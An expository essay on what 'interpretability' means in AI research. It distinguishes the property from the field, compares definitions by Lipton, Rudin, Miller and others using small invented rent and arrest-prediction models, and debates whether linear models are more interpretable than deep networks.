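# The meanings of "interpretability" and the decline of "transparency" in AI research

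## What are the two things people call "interpretability"?

In artificial intelligence, "interpretability" can mean a property of a model, namely how well a given person can understand the model or some stated aspect of it. It can also mean the research field of developing and testing methods for understanding models. Researchers often use both meanings in the same paper, but a statement that is true of the property can be false of the field.

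### Models, from a formula to a deep network

A model is a rule for turning inputs into an output. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) write it as a function f_θ that takes an input x and produces a prediction f_θ(x). The parameters, θ, are numbers inside the rule. Training, or fitting, sets them from past data, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. The separate quantities in the input are called features.

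A linear model multiplies each feature by a number called its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Here is an invented one that predicts the monthly rent of a flat in euros:

rent = 300 + 12 × (floor area in m²) − 25 × (distance from the centre in km) − 2 × (age of the building in years)

It has three features and four parameters (300, 12, −25 and −2). A developer would not normally pick those four numbers by hand. A training procedure would search for the values that bring the predicted rents as close as possible to the actual rents of, say, several thousand flats. For a flat of 60 m², 4 km from the centre, in a building 30 years old, the prediction is:

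300 + (12 × 60) − (25 × 4) − (2 × 30) = 300 + 720 − 100 − 60 = 860 euros

Anyone can check this by hand and predict what the model will do with other flats, because each additional kilometre lowers the prediction for any flat by 25 euros. They would then know how the model computes, but they can't learn from the formula alone whether landlords actually charge 12 euros for each additional square metre, which is a fact about the housing market.

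Each unit in a deep neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, much as the rent formula does, and then applies a non-linear step, commonly one that replaces any negative result with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The non-linear steps make the effect of a feature depend on the values of the others; without them, the whole network would be equivalent to one linear formula. Suppose one unit in a rent network computes 0.5 × area − 8 × distance + 10 and replaces negative results with zero. For the 60 m² flat at 4 km it gives 8, and half a kilometre further out it gives 4. At 8 km the sum is −24, so the unit gives zero, and an extra kilometre changes nothing. No single number describes how an extra kilometre affects this unit's output, and a large language model has billions of parameters.

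During training, a network's middle layers also learn to detect patterns that nobody specified. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus inspected an image-recognition network and found that its early layers detected edges, while deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Researchers call these internal patterns features too, so the word covers both a model's inputs and what it has learned to detect. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms behind the resulting capabilities.

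A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they do not understand. *What is Interpretability?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), defines such models as ones whose decision process is opaque even to experts. Gambhir and colleagues call common language models black boxes for a different reason, which is that companies keep them proprietary and users cannot see inside. A model can therefore be a black box because it is secret or because it is complex. If a landlord hid the rent formula, it would be a black box to tenants, even if any of them could understand it in a minute once they saw it. A large network can be a black box even when anyone may download its parameters, because a person who reads through those numbers learns almost nothing about how it works.

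### A property and a field

Compare two sentences: "This model is interpretable" and "She works on interpretability".

In "This model is interpretable", the word describes a property that a model can have to a greater or lesser degree. A rent formula with three features is easier to follow than one with three hundred, and a statistician may be able to follow the longer formula when a tenant can't. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment written for policymakers, defines interpretability in this sense as "the degree to which humans can understand the inner workings of an AI model". The definition doesn't specify which humans, and it depends on what "understand" means. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* offers an unusually concrete test, which is that people understand a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its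 behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Anyone who has the rent formula can predict all of its outputs. No one can yet do the same for a large language model, though a researcher may be able to predict some narrow piece of its behaviour.

In the sentence "She works on interpretability", the word refers to a field of work rather than to how understandable a model is. Barez and colleagues give a current definition of this sense: "the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do". The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, also defines interpretability as the practice of interpreting AI systems, and remarks that "interpretation" would have been the simpler name. He suggests in a footnote that the label may have begun with a somewhat different practice, designing systems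 that are easy to interpret, but he cites no documents to support this.

Most machine-learning researchers work on prediction, whereas researchers in the field of interpretability are "in the explanation business", according to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). If a network forecasts the weather well, a forecaster would be satisfied, but an interpretability researcher would still want to know which structures inside it led to the forecast. The field also has its own institutions, including workshops and, since 2020, a track at the main conference on computational linguistics (Saphra and Wiegreffe, *Mechanistic?*, 2024).

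Its boundaries are loose. Chalmers includes both "behavioural" interpretability, which analyses only inputs and outputs, and "mechanistic" interpretability, which studies what happens inside. Barez and colleagues' definition excludes work that merely observes model outputs, but their survey elsewhere lists behavioural evaluation among the approaches to interpretability.

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* avoids confusion by having separate entries for the field, which it calls "interpretability research", and the property. Elsewhere, readers usually have to infer the meaning from the grammar. For example, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) opens with "Interpretability aims to explain the behavior of deep neural networks." Here "interpretability" must mean the field, because a property can't have an aim.

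That opening sentence also shows how much the two meanings differ, because deep neural networks are the standard example of models with little of the property. Orgad and colleagues focus on deep learning and on foundation models, which are large networks that developers adapt to many tasks. Barez and colleagues concentrate on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. A field that studied only interpretable models would have no such gap. The evidence that the field studies mostly opaque models comes from its members' consistent accounts of their own work, not from a count of papers.

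Conversely, a model can be highly interpretable with no research done on it, as the rent formula is. Gambhir and colleagues count Newtonian gravity among the interpretable models, and say that simple linear models and shallow decision trees (short chains of yes-or-no questions) may also qualify. Physicists could follow how Newton's law turns two masses and a distance into a force centuries before interpretability research began. Gambhir and colleagues add that the law would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant were 1, because interpretability depends mainly on a model's form and much less on its particular numbers. Similarly, changing the 12 in the rent formula to 13 leaves it exactly as easy to follow.

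Work in the field can affect the property. Since the property depends on the person, a researcher who works out how a network performs some task makes that network more interpretable without changing its parameters, at least for herself and her readers and in that one respect. Part of the field also tries to make networks interpretable from the start. One method that Barez and colleagues cover is to train networks in which most of the weights are zero, which leaves fewer connections to trace.

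### Three neighbouring terms

When a model is a black box, people can still try to explain its behaviour after training by applying a separate method, which produces a post-hoc explanation. For a rent network, the method might change each feature a little, record how far the prediction moves, and report that distance mattered most for this flat. Gambhir and colleagues contrast post-hoc techniques with intrinsic ones, in which the designer builds a model that people can understand directly, such as the rent formula. A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about how the model works even when the predicted rent is correct. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that explanation techniques can produce inaccurate or oversimplified pictures of a complex model, and that a language model's explanation of its own decisions can also mislead.

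Explainability is, roughly, the capacity to give reasons for a model's outputs. Transparency, as researchers have used the word, is the opposite of being a black box: a person can see how the model works. (In law the same word usually means a duty to disclose information.)

Authors disagree about how these terms relate to interpretability. Chalmers notes that some treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, but he distinguishes them by audience. Gambhir and colleagues distinguish them by subject matter. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of research on making AI systems behave as people intend, treats explainability and transparency as two branches of interpretability research.

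| | Interpretability | Explainability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Explanation for theorists, often technical | Explanation for users and others whom a decision affects, usually in plain terms | Not part of the distinction |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Understanding a model's structure and how it reaches its output | Connecting that structure to what a scientific field already knows | "Structural transparency" is a gloss on interpretability |
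| *AI Alignment* | The research area as a whole | Research into why a model gives a specific output | Research into a model's internals |

The three schemes classify the facts about the 860-euro flat differently. For Chalmers, a letter telling the tenant that the distance and the age of the building lowered the figure would be explainability, and a statistician's study of the weights would be interpretability. Gambhir and colleagues would also call the statistician's study interpretability, but they would speak of explainability only after someone had matched the 12 euros per square metre with something known about housing. *AI Alignment* puts the reason this flat came out at 860 euros under explainability and the four parameters under transparency, although for a linear model one line of arithmetic shows both.

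Whether a model can be explainable but not interpretable depends on which definitions are used. Gambhir and colleagues hold that such models do not, in general, exist, because a scientist has to find some structure in a model before she can connect that structure to anything. The definitions Chalmers uses allow such models. For example, a patient might receive a sound plain-language reason for a diagnosis from a system whose internals theorists still don't understand.

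Interpretability by itself has no settled definition either. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty in designing interpretable systems to this lack, and cites Murphy's 2023 assertion that no universal mathematical definition exists or ever will. The paper proposes a general definition, but acknowledges that directly verifying whether a model meets it is intractable.

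### The open questions

Some of the remaining questions are about interpretability as a property of models. For a model to count as interpretable, must a person be able to work through the whole calculation, attach a meaning to each part, or understand the procedure that trained it? Are linear models more interpretable than deep networks, as many people assume? What have experiments and mathematical proofs shown about simple models?

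Other questions are historical. How did the name of a property become the name of a field? When did researchers stop using "transparency" to mean much the same thing as "interpretability", and why did the word spread in law and policy as researchers used it less? One hypothesis is that its legal connotations led researchers to avoid it. Testing this means looking at who used which word, and when. A practical question is what goes wrong when readers mistake a claim about the field for a claim about a model, and how a writer can prevent it.

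## What would make a model interpretable?

Researchers have defined a model's interpretability in several ways, which differ over what a person has to understand and who that person is. The differences are easier to see in two small models that both predict whether someone will be arrested within two years.

One of the models is real. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives it as an example of a model that people can read. An algorithm called CORELS learned it from records from Broward County, Florida:

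1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A list of rules like this is a short decision tree in which each question leads either to a prediction or to the next question.

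The other model is an invented neural network. Its inputs are age, the number of prior offences and sex (1 for a man, 0 for a woman). Its middle layer has two units, u and v:

u = 4 − 0.2 × age + 0.3 × priors + 0.5 × sex

v = −1 − 0.02 × age + 0.5 × priors + 0.1 × sex

If u or v is negative, it becomes zero. The network then computes 2u + 3v − 1 and predicts an arrest if the result is above zero.

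For a 22-year-old man with two prior offences, the tree's second rule predicts an arrest. In the network, u is 0.7 and v is −0.34, which becomes zero, so the result is 0.4 and the network also predicts an arrest.

### Understanding how the model works

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers often called models interpretable without defining the term, and that those who did define it meant different things. He distinguished transparency, which is about how a model works, from post-hoc interpretability, which is about what else people can learn from it. In his account, a model can be transparent as a whole (simulatability), in its parts (decomposability), or in the way it was trained (algorithmic transparency).

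A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Both models meet this standard, since the tree takes a few seconds and the network takes eight multiplications and some addition. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he doesn't expect people to disagree very widely about it because human patience and memory are limited.

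A decision tree that is ten questions deep can contain 1,023 questions, although any one prediction uses only ten of them. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two versions, one based on the size of the whole model and one based on the work needed for a single prediction. No family of models is automatically simulatable under either version. A very deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact network, and Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. Räz (2024) has since examined how interpretability changes as models become more general. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a recent benchmark that still uses Lipton's categories, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

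Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The tree passes this test too, since every rule is a plain sentence. The network's inputs make sense, but its middle units don't correspond to anything people have a word for. For example, being young, having a record and being male all raise u. One more prior offence also has different effects on different people, adding 1.08 to the final result for the 22-year-old man, 1.5 for a 40-year-old man with five priors, and nothing for a 30-year-old man with one.

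Lipton warns that a part of a model can seem meaningful and still mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader who saw a positive weight could wrongly conclude that vaccines cause flu.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Lipton's example is the linear model, for which mathematicians can prove that training reaches a unique solution. CORELS comes with a guarantee of a similar kind. As Rudin explains, it looks for the list of rules that minimises

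(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ sets the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS proves that no other list does better, and for the Broward County records it took less than a minute. The proof doesn't rule out a tie.

Most methods for building trees offer no such proof. They add one condition at a time, and Rudin says they may use 200 conditions where five would have been as accurate. If one of those methods had produced the same four lines, the tree would be just as simulatable and decomposable but would lack this guarantee, and nobody could tell that by reading it. The usual way of training neural networks has no such guarantee either, even for a network this small.

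### What people have in common with black boxes

Lipton points out that people have none of these three kinds of transparency. A judge can give reasons for refusing bail, but no one can step through the workings of the judge's brain, give a meaning to each part, or prove anything about how the judge learned to decide. People may make decisions by one process and explain them by another. If people are interpretable, it is only in the post-hoc sense. Someone who calls judges interpretable because they can explain themselves, but rejects a network because its workings are opaque, applies two standards.

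Post-hoc interpretability covers any useful information that people extract from a trained model, whether or not it reveals how the model works. It includes explanations in words, pictures of what a network has learned, and past cases similar to the one being explained. A developer can also fit a simple model that imitates a complicated one for inputs close to a single case. These methods are attractive because people can get an explanation without giving up an accurate model.

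Both test models allow this, since a court clerk using either one could truthfully tell the 22-year-old that his age and his two prior offences counted against him. But Lipton cautions that developers who try to satisfy their audience may produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. He compares this with college admissions, where officials have disguised racial or gender discrimination by attributing decisions to "leadership" or "originality". He therefore asks researchers who claim post-hoc interpretability to state an objective and show that their explanations achieve it.

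### Understanding a decision and predicting it

Other definitions are based on what an observer can understand. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", and treats "explainability" as a synonym. Explaining a decision is one way to help the observer understand it, and another is to build a model whose decisions are easier to understand.

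Explanation can be much less demanding than simulatability. Miller surveyed research on explanation in philosophy and psychology and reported that people rarely want the complete cause of an event. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and they select one or two causes to explain it. Most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops, though they could not trace every cause.

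Someone might ask why the model predicted an arrest for the 22-year-old rather than no arrest. A reader of the tree can point to the second rule and say that the prediction would have been different with one prior offence, or at the age of 24. A reader of the network has to change the inputs and see what happens. The prediction reverses if the man has one prior offence instead of two, is a year older, or is a woman. These are good answers, so the network does fairly well by Miller's definition, even though its units have no clear meaning. A very large network might also do well on a single decision, if someone could find out which changes would reverse it.

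A second group of definitions is based on prediction rather than understanding. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, call a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". To measure this in a pilot study, they asked participants to assign new images to groups after seeing either all the images, typical examples, typical and untypical examples together, or a random selection. They recorded how often participants were right and how many minutes they took per question. Only three people took part, answering 21 questions each, so the study is more useful as an example of how to measure interpretability than for its results.

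The definition changed slightly as it spread. Christoph Molnar's textbook, in its chapter *Interpretability*, credits Kim and colleagues with the idea but defines interpretability by how far a human can "consistently" predict the result, dropping the word "efficiently." The omission matters because a patient person with a pencil and unlimited time could consistently predict the output of a very large network, though not efficiently.

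Two later papers put the idea into mathematics: *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, and Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. Let f be the model and h the user's mental picture of it. Let T₁ translate the model's inputs into terms that the user understands, and let T₂ do the same for its outputs. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input x,

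h(T₁(x)) = T₂(f(x))

The user can translate the input and make a prediction, or run the model and translate its output, and both methods must give the same answer. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* concludes that any function is interpretable in principle, though not to every user, and that interpretability comes in degrees.

Checking the equation for every input is feasible for the tree and the network, which between them need only a table of ages, offence counts and sexes. It is infeasible for images, since even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, about 10³⁰. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also rightly argue that predicting a model's output is essential to interpretability but not enough for it. Someone who had memorised the whole table for the network would predict every output without knowing that u and v exist. Being able to predict a model's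 output also does not guarantee that people will use the model well. In the experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2018), people found small, visible models easier to simulate, but seeing a model's workings made them worse at catching its large mistakes.

### Interpretable to whom?

The terms "a person" and "a user" don't specify who has to understand the model. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles people can have in relation to a machine-learning system: creators, operators, executors (who make the decision), decision-subjects, data-subjects and examiners. One person can have several roles. A judge who consults a system about bail, for example, is usually both operator and executor. The software company that built the system is the creator, and the defendant is the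 decision-subject. Earlier defendants are data-subjects because the company trained the system on their records. If the defendant appeals, the lawyers who investigate the decision are examiners.

Tomsett and colleagues define interpretability as the degree to which such an agent gains, and can use, two kinds of information. The first is the explanations the system gives. The second is information about the system's workings and training data, which they call transparency, using the word more broadly than Lipton does. Creators need both kinds because they want to improve the system. Executors mostly need explanations. Data-subjects don't normally see any outputs, so only transparency can help them.

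The tree works well for most of these people. A defendant can see which rule applied and check whether the court counted their prior offences correctly. But an earlier defendant can't learn from the same four lines whether their own record helped to shape them. People's needs can also conflict, as when a lender wants to understand its scoring system thoroughly but prefers that applicants don't, in case they learn how to game it.

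Some authors go further and define interpretability relative to a particular person. The appendix to *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects definitions from across the field, including one by Berente and colleagues in which interpretability "highlights the interpreter, not the algorithm" and depends on how that individual learns. Under this definition, a model could be interpretable to someone who reads a chart of it but not to a colleague who reads the equations.

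*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) describes the user more formally, as someone with a fixed vocabulary and limited time or computing power. The user can be an expert, a group of people or even another AI. A model is interpretable for such a user if its words mean what they mean to the user, its output depends only on the concepts in that vocabulary, and it combines those concepts only in ways the user can manage. A rule with a thousand conditions fails the last requirement even if every condition is clear. For a judge, the tree would probably meet all three requirements, provided that "prior offence" in the Florida records means what the judge takes it to mean. The network uses the same inputs, but its weighted sums may be more than a judge can handle in court, though a statistician would have no trouble with them.

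### How to find out whether a model is interpretable

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain a system to a human, or to present it to one "in understandable terms". This definition isn't very specific, and they acknowledge that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. Their main contribution is a scheme for testing claims of interpretability, which they proposed because they thought researchers were relying on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

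They also say that software that sorts letters by postal code doesn't need to provide explanations, because engineers have studied the problem well and tested the systems in real use. Explanations become valuable when the people who set a model's goal could not write down everything they cared about. For instance, a bail model's formal goal might be accuracy, while the court also cares about fairness, which is difficult to specify completely.

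The most demanding of their three levels of evaluation is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do the real task. Researchers might give the tree to one group of judges and the network to another, then compare how many errors each group catches. As a baseline for such studies, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend measuring how much explanations written by other people help with the same task.

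Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that laypeople can do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output for a given person, which is called forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, they say what would have to change to get a different output. Researchers can use the two simulation tasks to score models under the definitions based on prediction and on causes. Volunteers would probably be faster and more accurate with the tree than with the network, but nobody has tested this with these two models.

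Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights. This avoids the expense of experiments with people, but Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate after such experiments have shown that the stand-in is a good one. Comparing different kinds of model is especially difficult. For example, there is no standard way to compare a tree's three rules with a network's eleven parameters.

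### Reading a model and explaining one

Rudin distinguishes interpretable models from explained ones. In her terms, an interpretable model has a form that people can use directly, and it provides its own explanation. An explained model is a black box paired with a second, simpler model that imitates its outputs. She doesn't offer one definition of interpretability for all purposes, because what counts as interpretable depends on the domain. In one domain it may mean that a model has few rules, and in another it may mean that a predicted risk never falls when a particular measurement rises.

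Her first argument against explained models is that a second model that matched the black box completely would make the black box unnecessary. If the match is incomplete, some of the explanations are wrong. For example, a second model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

Even perfect agreement between two models wouldn't show that one faithfully explains the other, because they can reach the same outputs through different calculations. Suppose that a company kept the network secret and offered the tree as an explanation of it. The two agree on the 22-year-old man with two priors, on a 19-year-old man with none and on a 40-year-old man with five. They disagree about a 22-year-old woman with two priors, for whom only the tree predicts an arrest. More importantly, the tree would mislead the 22-year-old man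 even though it matches the network's prediction for him. Its second rule doesn't mention sex, so he would conclude that his sex played no part, but the network would have predicted no arrest for a woman with the same age and record.

Rudin thinks that ProPublica, a news organisation, mistook an approximation for an explanation when it studied COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used in parole and bail decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations, but outsiders can't check because the formula is secret. Judging by its documentation, Rudin adds, COMPAS would be an interpretable model if the company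 published the formula. She would like researchers to call such approximations summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

The invented network is hard to place in Rudin's scheme. She calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for any human to comprehend. The network is neither, yet it is harder to read than the tree. She does allow for a spectrum of interpretable models. But not all researchers use her terms as she does. In *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Leblanc (2023) notes that many papers use "interpretability" for what he, largely following Rudin, calls explainability.

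Leblanc's main objection is that people can't learn everything they may want to know from a readable model. His example is Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that look very different on a graph but produce almost the same regression line. Someone who has only the line can't tell which data it came from, or whether a line was a sensible choice.

The tree predicts an arrest for a 22-year-old woman with three prior offences but not for a 19-year-old woman with three, because the first rule covers only men and the second begins at 21. Anyone can work this out in seconds, but it still looks odd. Perhaps few young women in the records had three priors, so a rule for them would not have reduced the error enough to justify adding it. To check this, a reader would need the data and the value of λ as well as the four lines. Leblanc therefore recommends explaining interpretable models too. He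 also regards interpretability as a matter of opinion on which competent people can differ.

In a journal article also called *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) challenge the division between the two kinds of model on philosophical grounds. They argue that neural networks are already explainable, however large they are. The arithmetic that leads from the man's details to 0.4 explains the network's output, just as a chain of deductions from laws explains a physical event. An explanation with more steps is harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. The new explanation may cover all or part of the original, apply to one case or every case, and be exact or approximate. Rudin's worry about unfaithful explanations applies most strongly to the approximate ones.

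### Form and content

Gambhir and colleagues, the physicists who separate a model's structure from its scientific content, would call the tree interpretable as it stands. It would become explainable if a criminologist could connect the cut-offs at 20 and 23 to what researchers know about age and crime.

Knowing how a model's parameters affect its result is different from knowing why the model has the form it does. For example, astronomers describe the density of dark matter around galaxies with simple formulas fitted to simulations. Everyone can see what each parameter does, but nobody can explain why the formulas have the shape they do.

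Gambhir and colleagues suggest description length, roughly how much one has to write down to specify a model, as an analogy for interpretability. The two test models are close by that standard, since each fits in a few lines. The researchers also consider access to the model, published code and a documented training procedure important, and they say that any ranking of models is partly subjective.

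Other authors use the same two words in almost the opposite way. In the collection by Zschech and colleagues, Broniatowski uses "explanation" for an accurate description of the mechanism behind an output, and "interpretation" for relating the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals. Gambhir and colleagues would count a page showing how the network arrives at 0.4 as a contribution to interpretability, while Broniatowski would call it an explanation.

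The table compares the definitions. Kim and colleagues, Doshi-Velez and Kim, and Rudin suggest the measures in their rows, while Gambhir and colleagues offer theirs only as an analogy. Each of the other measures is one that would fit the definition in its row.

| Definition | What is understood | By whom | How it could be measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability (Lipton) | The whole calculation | A person with limited time | Time and errors when people compute outputs by hand |
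| Decomposability (Lipton) | Each input, parameter and calculation | A person who knows what the inputs mean | Share of the parts that people can describe correctly |
| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton) | The training procedure | Mostly specialists | A proof, for example that training reaches a unique solution |
| Post-hoc interpretability (Lipton) | Something useful about the model, not necessarily its mechanism | Practitioners and end users | Success at an objective stated in advance |
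| Understanding causes (Miller) | The cause of a decision | An observer | Whether people can say what would have changed the decision |
| Predicting results (Kim and colleagues) | What the output will be | A user | Accuracy and time per prediction |
| Interpretability by role (Tomsett and colleagues) | Whatever the role requires | A creator, operator, executor, decision-subject, data-subject or examiner | Whether people in that role achieve their goals |
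| Presentation in understandable terms (Doshi-Velez and Kim) | Left open | A human | Real tasks, simplified tasks, or a validated stand-in such as tree depth |
| Interpretable form (Rudin) | The model itself, without a second model | People who work in the domain | A measure suited to the domain, often the number of rules or terms |
| Structure (Gambhir and colleagues) | The model's form and how it reaches its output | The model's designer or user | Description length, as an analogy |

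## Are linear models more interpretable than deep networks?

Organisations sometimes choose a linear model over a more complicated one because they expect to understand it better. According to Lipton, the American credit-scoring company FICO gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a kind of linear model that produces probabilities. Lipton doubts the general claim that linear models are more interpretable, while the philosopher Tim Räz defends much of it. They disagree partly because people may want to understand either the model or the part of the world it describes.

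### The case for linear models

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, asks how well people can understand the function a trained model computes, meaning what it predicts for any given input. He sets aside how training produced the model and whether its predictions match the world. Linear models do very well by this standard, for four reasons that the rent formula illustrates.

Linear models have a simple geometry. The graph of a linear model with one feature is a straight line, and with two features it is a flat surface. With more features the graph is still flat, and Räz finds it implausible that a model becomes unintelligible just because nobody can draw its graph.

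The weights also have a direct meaning. The 12 in the rent formula is the number of euros each extra square metre adds to the prediction. A number deep inside a network can't be read this way, because its effect on the output depends on everything in the later layers.

Linear models are additive, so no feature changes the effect of another. In a linear model of rent, for example, floor area might add 720 euros to the prediction for a 60 m² flat, regardless of its location or the building's age. A reader can therefore study each feature separately and add up the results.

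Finally, in a linear model, the same change to an input always has the same effect on the prediction. Someone who finds that an extra kilometre lowers the prediction for one flat by 25 euros knows that it does the same for every flat. Only linear models have this property. Someone who knows how a decision tree behaves for small flats cannot infer how it behaves for large ones, and a unit in a neural network may respond strongly to an extra kilometre near the centre and not at all further out.

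Räz thinks a model is harder for people to grasp if it has more inputs, more parameters, more complicated responses to single inputs, or more complicated interactions between inputs. Deep networks are usually hard to grasp in all four ways. A linear model's responses are linear and its inputs don't interact, but it can have an enormous number of inputs and weights. Lipton starts from this point about size in arguing against the claim that linear models are more interpretable.

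### Too many features, or obscure ones

Lipton accepts the claim for algorithmic transparency, since linear models have a guaranteed unique solution and deep networks don't. But the solution is unique only if no feature is an exact combination of the others, or if the training procedure has an extra rule for breaking ties. If the rent data listed each flat's floor area in both square metres and square feet, for example, a procedure that only minimised the error could divide the weight between the two columns in infinitely many ways, all predicting the same rents.

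The number of features can matter more than the type of model for simulatability, which is a person's ability to work through the whole calculation. In an earlier KDnuggets essay, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, Lipton asked what happens to a linear model with a million features. A person doing one multiplication per second without stopping would need more than eleven days to make one prediction with such a model, whereas the small invented network that predicted arrests took eight multiplications. Summarizing the prediction by its five largest contributions might not help either, because if the evidence is spread thinly over all the features, as it can be in genomics, the summary leaves out most of the reasons for the prediction.

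But a typical network with the same million inputs would need even more arithmetic. Räz similarly replies that any kind of model becomes too hard for people to grasp as its number of inputs grows. So Lipton's objection shows that not every linear model is easier to follow than every network, but a linear model may still be easier to follow than a network with the same inputs.

In practice, linear models and deep networks often take different inputs. Deep networks can work from raw or lightly processed data. To match their accuracy, developers of linear models often have to engineer the features first, for example by replacing hundreds of measurements with a few mathematical combinations of them. A weight of 0.3 on such a combination is exact, but a doctor can't say what it means, so the model is no longer decomposable. Lipton cites his own work with colleagues on medical records, where linear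 models came close to the accuracy of recurrent networks (which process a series of measurements in order) only by losing decomposability in this way.

Lipton concludes that developers who choose between linear and deep models must often trade algorithmic transparency against decomposability. This gives deep networks too much credit. Their inputs may be meaningful, but decomposability also requires each internal calculation to have a meaning, which is not the case in most networks. Linear models with engineered features also lack decomposability, because their inputs are hard to understand.

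Even when everyone understands a feature, its weight can be hard to read. These invented figures for 200 people show how the weight on vaccination in Lipton's flu example can change sign:

| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 1 of 20 caught flu (5%) | 8 of 80 caught flu (10%) |
| Old | 16 of 80 caught flu (20%) | 5 of 20 caught flu (25%) |
| Everyone | 17 of 100 caught flu (17%) | 13 of 100 caught flu (13%) |

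A linear model that includes both old age and vaccination gives vaccination a weight of −5 percentage points, which is the difference within each age group. A model fitted to the same data that includes only vaccination gives it a weight of +4 points, because most of the vaccinated people are old. Lipton's earlier essay makes a similar point about diabetes. A feature such as sugar intake may lose much of its weight once the model also includes blood glucose. When features are highly correlated, a feature that should count towards a diagnosis can even get a negative weight.

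### A large weight on a feature that predicts nothing

One might hope that a large weight at least shows that a feature is related to the outcome. It doesn't. Let y be the outcome and n some noise, and let each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. One instrument records both together, so x1 = y + n. A second instrument records only the noise, so x2 = n. There are four equally likely cases:

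| y | n | x1 = y + n | x2 = n | x1 − x2 | 0.5 × x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The linear model x1 − x2 equals y in every row, because subtracting x2 removes the noise from x1. But x2 by itself gives no information about y. Whether x2 is 1 or −1, y is +1 in one case and −1 in the other. Because the model's weights are 1 and −1, a reader might still conclude that x2 matters as much as x1 and that a high x2 is a sign of a low y.

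Now suppose that the developer drops x2 and fits a model to x1 alone by least squares, the standard method, which makes the total squared error as small as possible. The averages of x1 and y are both zero, so the model needs no constant, and the best weight is

(sum of x1 × y) / (sum of x1²) = (2 + 0 + 0 + 2) / (4 + 0 + 0 + 4) = 0.5

The weight on x1 has fallen from 1 to 0.5, although the relationship between x1 and y has not changed. The new predictions, shown in the last column of the table, are right in the first and last rows. In the middle rows, the noise cancels the signal, so the model can only predict zero.

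Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used an example of this form to warn neuroscientists against taking large weights as evidence of where the relevant brain activity was, as they often did when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings. The first instrument might be a sensor that picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and the second a sensor that picks up only the heartbeat. A surgeon who relied on the weights might cut the wrong areas. In another of their examples, a channel that contains no information about the outcome correctly receives twice the weight of the channel that does, with the same sign.

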